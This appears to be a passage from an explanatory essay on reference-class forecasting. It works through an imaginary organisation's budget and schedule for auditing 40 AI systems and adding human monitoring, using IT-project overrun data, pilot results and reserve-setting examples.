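Applying the old 80 percent uplift gives a new P80 of $648,000, but that is right only if AI reduces surprises in the same proportion as planned work. If the surprises come mainly from testing, approval and faults that nobody has found yet, the old allowance of $320,000 should stay the same, which gives a P80 of $680,000. The second figure is safer until the company has enough AI-assisted repairs to calculate a new uplift.

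Those records should include which model the engineers used and when. A company that measured its savings with Opus 4.6 would have reason to measure them again after switching to Fable 5, and to keep using the old approval and monitoring times in its forecasts until it has evidence that those have changed too.

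## A worked forecast for an organisation with forty AI systems

The following case is an illustration: the organisation and its prices are imaginary, but the records of past projects are real.

Suppose an organisation plans to audit its 40 AI systems and add human review and monitoring to each. Its staff estimate that this will take nine months and cost $4 million, or $100,000 per system: $50,000 for the audit, $30,000 for software such as alerts and reviewers' screens, and $20,000 for getting access, training reviewers and obtaining approval. The job is finished when every system has a working monitor and trained reviewers. Reviewers' pay after that belongs in a separate budget, because the IT cost records leave out running costs.

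### The cost

The $4 million is an inside view, so the staff check how similar estimates have turned out. They start with IT projects, since much of the work is connecting new software and procedures to existing computer systems. The figures in the table below come from two papers by Flyvbjerg and colleagues. The P50 and the 4 percent chance are from the 2022 study, and the other two figures are from the 2026 comparison of project types.

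| Result | Ratio to estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| P50 | 1.0 | $4 million |
| 18 percent chance of costing more | 1.5 | $6 million |
| Mean | 1.73 | $6.9 million |
| 4 percent chance of costing more | 4.0 | $16 million |

The P80 is slightly below $6 million, so even a budget with an 80 percent chance of being enough would be less than the mean. The mean is this high because the distribution has a fat tail. Out of 100 organisations in the same position, about 11 would spend more than $8 million each, and together they would account for more than half of the total spending.

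A reserve of $2 million on top of the $4 million would therefore be enough about 82 percent of the time. Adding another $900,000 to bring the total up to the mean would raise that only to about 86 percent. Neither reserve offers much protection against a disaster. Half of the cases that exceed $6 million cost more than about $9 million, and the average cost of those that exceed $6 million is about $23 million.

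A single organisation probably can't set aside that much, but it can decide in advance when to stop. If it stopped at $8 million and withdrew any unfinished systems, its mean cost would fall from $6.9 million to about $4.1 million. The lower figure leaves out the cost of doing the withdrawn systems' work some other way, and it assumes that the board would keep to the limit.

The mean matters more to someone paying for many such programmes. A ministry funding a hundred of them should expect to pay closer to $690 million than $400 million.

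The mean also depends on which IT projects the staff use for comparison. Private-sector projects had a mean ratio of 1.4 and public-sector ones 2.1, which would give mean costs of $5.6 million and $8.4 million. The means for different kinds of software ranged from 1.3 to 2.2, or $5.2 million to $8.8 million. The medians were all 0.9 or 1.0, so the P50 hardly changes. Supply chain software has one of the highest means, at 2.2, but one of its 684 projects cost 280 times its estimate. Without that project, the mean would be about 1.8. The staff shouldn't give much weight to differences of this size.

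Buying a standard monitoring product may not reduce the risk of going over budget either. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that about a quarter of public-sector projects using standard software ran more than 25 percent over budget, compared with 18 percent of those using custom-built software.

### The nine months

Costs and schedules overrun differently, so the same ratios don't apply to the nine months. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), a forecast for a Swiss waste repository, calculated separate uplifts from past nuclear projects. For the P80, it recommended adding 202 percent to the cost and 104 percent to the schedule. Applying the cost uplift to the schedule of a nine-month nuclear job would give about 27 months instead of about 18.

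For IT projects, cost ratios can understate or overstate delays. The median cost ratio of 1.0 would leave the plan at nine months, but public-sector IT projects typically took 24 percent longer than expected, which would make it about 11 months. In extreme cases, cost ratios overstate the delay. In Flyvbjerg and Budzier's 2011 data, one project in six was an extreme case, and these projects averaged a cost overrun of 200 percent but a schedule overrun of almost 70 percent.

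The organisation therefore needs schedule data. The British government's 2020 figures for IT projects in all countries give a P50 of nine months and a P80 of about 14. The figures for British projects alone give about 14 and 22 months. None of these projects was an audit of 40 AI systems, so the organisation should present nine months as the staff's plan and show the other dates beside it. It should also be willing to use different reference classes for cost and time. In the Swiss study, underground mines had clearly smaller cost overruns than nuclear projects, but their delays did not differ significantly.

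### Other reference classes

The staff might object that IT projects are the wrong comparison. Two alternatives give lower means:

| Reference class | Mean cost | Chance of exceeding $6 million | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT projects | $6.9 million | 18% | 5,360 projects |
| Nuclear decommissioning | $5.4 million | 25% | 16 projects |
| Small code repairs | $2 million to $2.5 million | Unknown | Fixes by students |

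Nuclear decommissioning is a suitable comparison for the parts of the job that involve making something old safe. In both cases, the owner has to work with incomplete records, may find unexpected problems and must satisfy a regulator. But an organisation can switch off an AI system in an afternoon, while dismantling a reactor is physical work that can take decades.

The decommissioning record is also too short to show how likely an extreme overrun is. A 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of exceeding $6 million runs from about 7 to 52 percent. Even if extreme overruns were as common in decommissioning as in IT, there would be about an even chance that none of 16 projects cost more than four times its estimate. The lower mean is therefore weak evidence that the audit will be cheap.

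The class of small code repairs suits work on known, separate faults with a clear finish. The figures in the table put fixes at roughly 50 to 60 percent of the predicted time, based on the student trials of SonarQube. SonarQube makes its predictions from fixed rules. *Long-Term Evaluation of Technical Debt in Open-Source Software* (2020) gives the example of five minutes for a piece of overcomplicated code, plus one minute for each point above a complexity limit. The staff's flat $100,000 per system is also a fixed rule, but they don't yet know what is wrong with any of the systems. This class might suit a list of small corrections after the audit, but it shouldn't set the budget for the audit itself.

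IT projects remain the best starting point for the whole job. The work involves connected systems, outside suppliers and a lot of data, and there are enough past IT projects to show the large overruns. Because the job resembles several classes of project, the staff could also split it, comparing the software with IT projects and the audits with their own earlier audits, if they have any.

#### The objection that nobody has done this before

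The project manager may say that no reference class fits because the programme is unique. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate, from one to ten, their agreement that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about 5 percentage points higher, so projects rated ten overran by about 45 points more than those rated one. On a $4 million estimate, that difference would be about $1.8 million.

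The researchers then looked for precedents for the 59 projects rated seven or higher, and found that each project had one in the same organisation or industry. One manager had given a ten to installing a warehouse program that the company had already installed at nearly 1,000 other sites, explaining that no one had used it in the Czech Republic before.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that believing a project is unique causes overruns, because managers who believe it don't learn from other projects. A correlation can't establish this, because managers whose projects are in trouble may be more inclined to call them unique. The search for precedents is stronger evidence. Five of the 59 projects were bank compliance programmes, and each bank had completed a similar one before. Those programmes are probably closer to the 40-system audit than anything in the nuclear data, though the article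 doesn't report their overruns separately.

It also describes what to do when the only data come from a different field. In 2004 a Swedish official had to estimate the cost of decommissioning the country's nuclear plants, but Flyvbjerg had data only on transport projects. The official proposed treating the transport overruns as a minimum, collecting money from the nuclear industry on that basis, and raising the payments as Sweden learned more. The organisation could treat the IT figures the same way, especially if many of its systems come from suppliers who may refuse access.

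The staff should group past projects into classes by features they could have known beforehand. The blog post *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define “Similar”* (2026) describes a study that regrouped American transit projects by features such as track length, number of stations and the share of track underground. The new groups led to different uplifts for cost and time. The study left costs and delays out of the grouping, so nobody could choose a class because it gave a convenient answer. For the AI systems, the equivalent features might be who supplied each one, how many other programs use its output, and whether it can act without approval.

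### Changing one input at a time

The forecast also depends on what the staff assume about the job. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the IT ratios:

| Assumption | Estimate | 18 percent chance of costing more than | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | $4.0 million | $6.0 million | $6.9 million |
| Inventory finds 50 systems | $5.0 million | $7.5 million | $8.7 million |
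| Coding is ten times faster | $2.9 million | $4.4 million to $4.9 million | $5.1 million to $5.8 million |
| Nobody can yet repair four systems | $3.8 million, plus restrictions | $5.7 million, plus restrictions | $6.6 million, plus restrictions |

If the organisation completes its inventory before approving the budget and finds 50 systems instead of 40, the estimate rises by a quarter, and the other figures in the forecast rise too.

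Making coding ten times faster cuts the software cost per system from $30,000 to $3,000 but leaves the other $70,000 unchanged, so the total falls by only 27 percent. The lower figures in that row assume that the allowances for surprises shrink in proportion, while the higher figures keep those allowances at their original dollar amounts.

Suppose instead that the audit finds four agents whose safety claims depend on resisting every hidden instruction, which nobody knows how to guarantee. The organisation still pays $200,000 to audit them but saves another $200,000 by skipping repairs that wouldn't make the claims true. The estimate falls to $3.8 million, but the organisation is worse off because it has four systems it can't make as safe as it promised.

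The date for finishing all 40 also changes. If the four agents share one research problem with a 30 percent chance of never being solved, the chance of finishing all 40 is at most 70 percent, so there is no P80 date. If each agent has its own independent problem with the same odds, the chance is at most 24 percent, and there is no P50 date either. The organisation should forecast the other 36 systems separately so that it still has a useful schedule for them.

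### Counting the same risk twice

Suppose the board has approved the original $4 million, and a manager worries that ten more systems will turn up during the work. The manager adds $1 million for them and then adds 50 percent to the new total, which gives $7.5 million. This probably counts some of the growth twice, because the IT ratios already include any work that past projects took on after the decision to go ahead.

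The right figure is still $6 million if past overruns included as much growth of this kind as the manager expects, and $7.5 million if they included none. The answer is probably in between, because most IT projects start with a clearer scope than a remediation project at an organisation without a complete list of its AI systems. The IT data don't show how much of each overrun came from added scope, so the best way to settle this is to count the systems before approving the budget. The larger estimate then becomes the baseline, and the uplift covers what happens after the count.

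The staff could make the same mistake by adding $500,000 on top of the uplift in case suppliers delay access. The uplift already reflects such delays because it is based on the final costs of past projects, which include the effects of both the risks their planners listed and the ones they missed. Estimates in the IT data typically included up to 15 percent for surprises, so the staff can include a similar amount in their own estimate before applying the ratios.

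### Setting a reserve, running a pilot and restricting systems

The board can approve $4 million for the project manager and hold another $2 million itself. It should also set the $8 million stopping point now, before anyone has a half-finished project to defend.

The organisation can then test the estimate on five systems, chosen at random so that the staff don't pick the easy ones. Suppose remediating them costs $80,000, $90,000, $110,000, $130,000 and $290,000. The total is $700,000 instead of the planned $500,000. At the same average, all 40 systems would cost $5.6 million.

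Most of that increase depends on one expensive system. The other four averaged $102,500, close to the plan. If one system in five is expensive, $5.6 million is about right. But one case out of five is compatible with a true share from below 1 percent to about 72 percent, which would put the total between $4.3 million and $9 million. The staff should find out why the fifth system cost so much and check how many of the remaining 35 have the same cause.

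They also shouldn't apply the full 50 percent uplift to the new $5.6 million. The uplift was there to cover bad news like the pilot's results, so this would count it twice. Dropping the uplift altogether would assume no more surprises. Flyvbjerg and colleagues have no data on when overruns appeared during IT projects, so their data can't be used to decide how much of the uplift to keep. The $6 million now leaves only $400,000 above the expected cost. The board can add money or reduce the number of systems before the main work starts.

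The five pilot systems are an eighth of the job. According to *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*, updated forecasts for construction projects are typically reliable when the work is 70 to 80 percent complete, which here would mean about 30 systems. The staff should therefore update the forecast several times as the work proceeds. They should also record how long each pilot system took and how much of that time was spent waiting, since the pilot provides the first schedule data for this job.

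A pilot can easily miss the systems that nobody can repair. If four of the 40 are in this group, a random sample of five has a 57 percent chance of including none of them. Before the pilot, the staff should check whether any of the 40 systems' safety claims depend on unsolved research. This takes much less work than a full audit.

The organisation also has to decide what happens to systems that aren't ready after nine months. If the whole job takes 14 months at a steady pace, about 15 systems will still lack review and monitoring at that point. The staff should start with the systems that could do the most harm, and the board should decide now which of the others it would restrict or switch off at nine months.

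The choice for each of the four agents depends on whether a restriction can make it safe enough while leaving it worth running. Suppose one agent saves $200,000 a year in staff time, and having a person approve each of its actions costs $120,000. Keeping it still saves the organisation $80,000 a year. If another saves $60,000 and needs $90,000 of approvals, withdrawing it is safer and cheaper. The organisation should withdraw any agent that has to act faster than a person can check, regardless of the savings, unless it can remove the agent's power to do serious harm.
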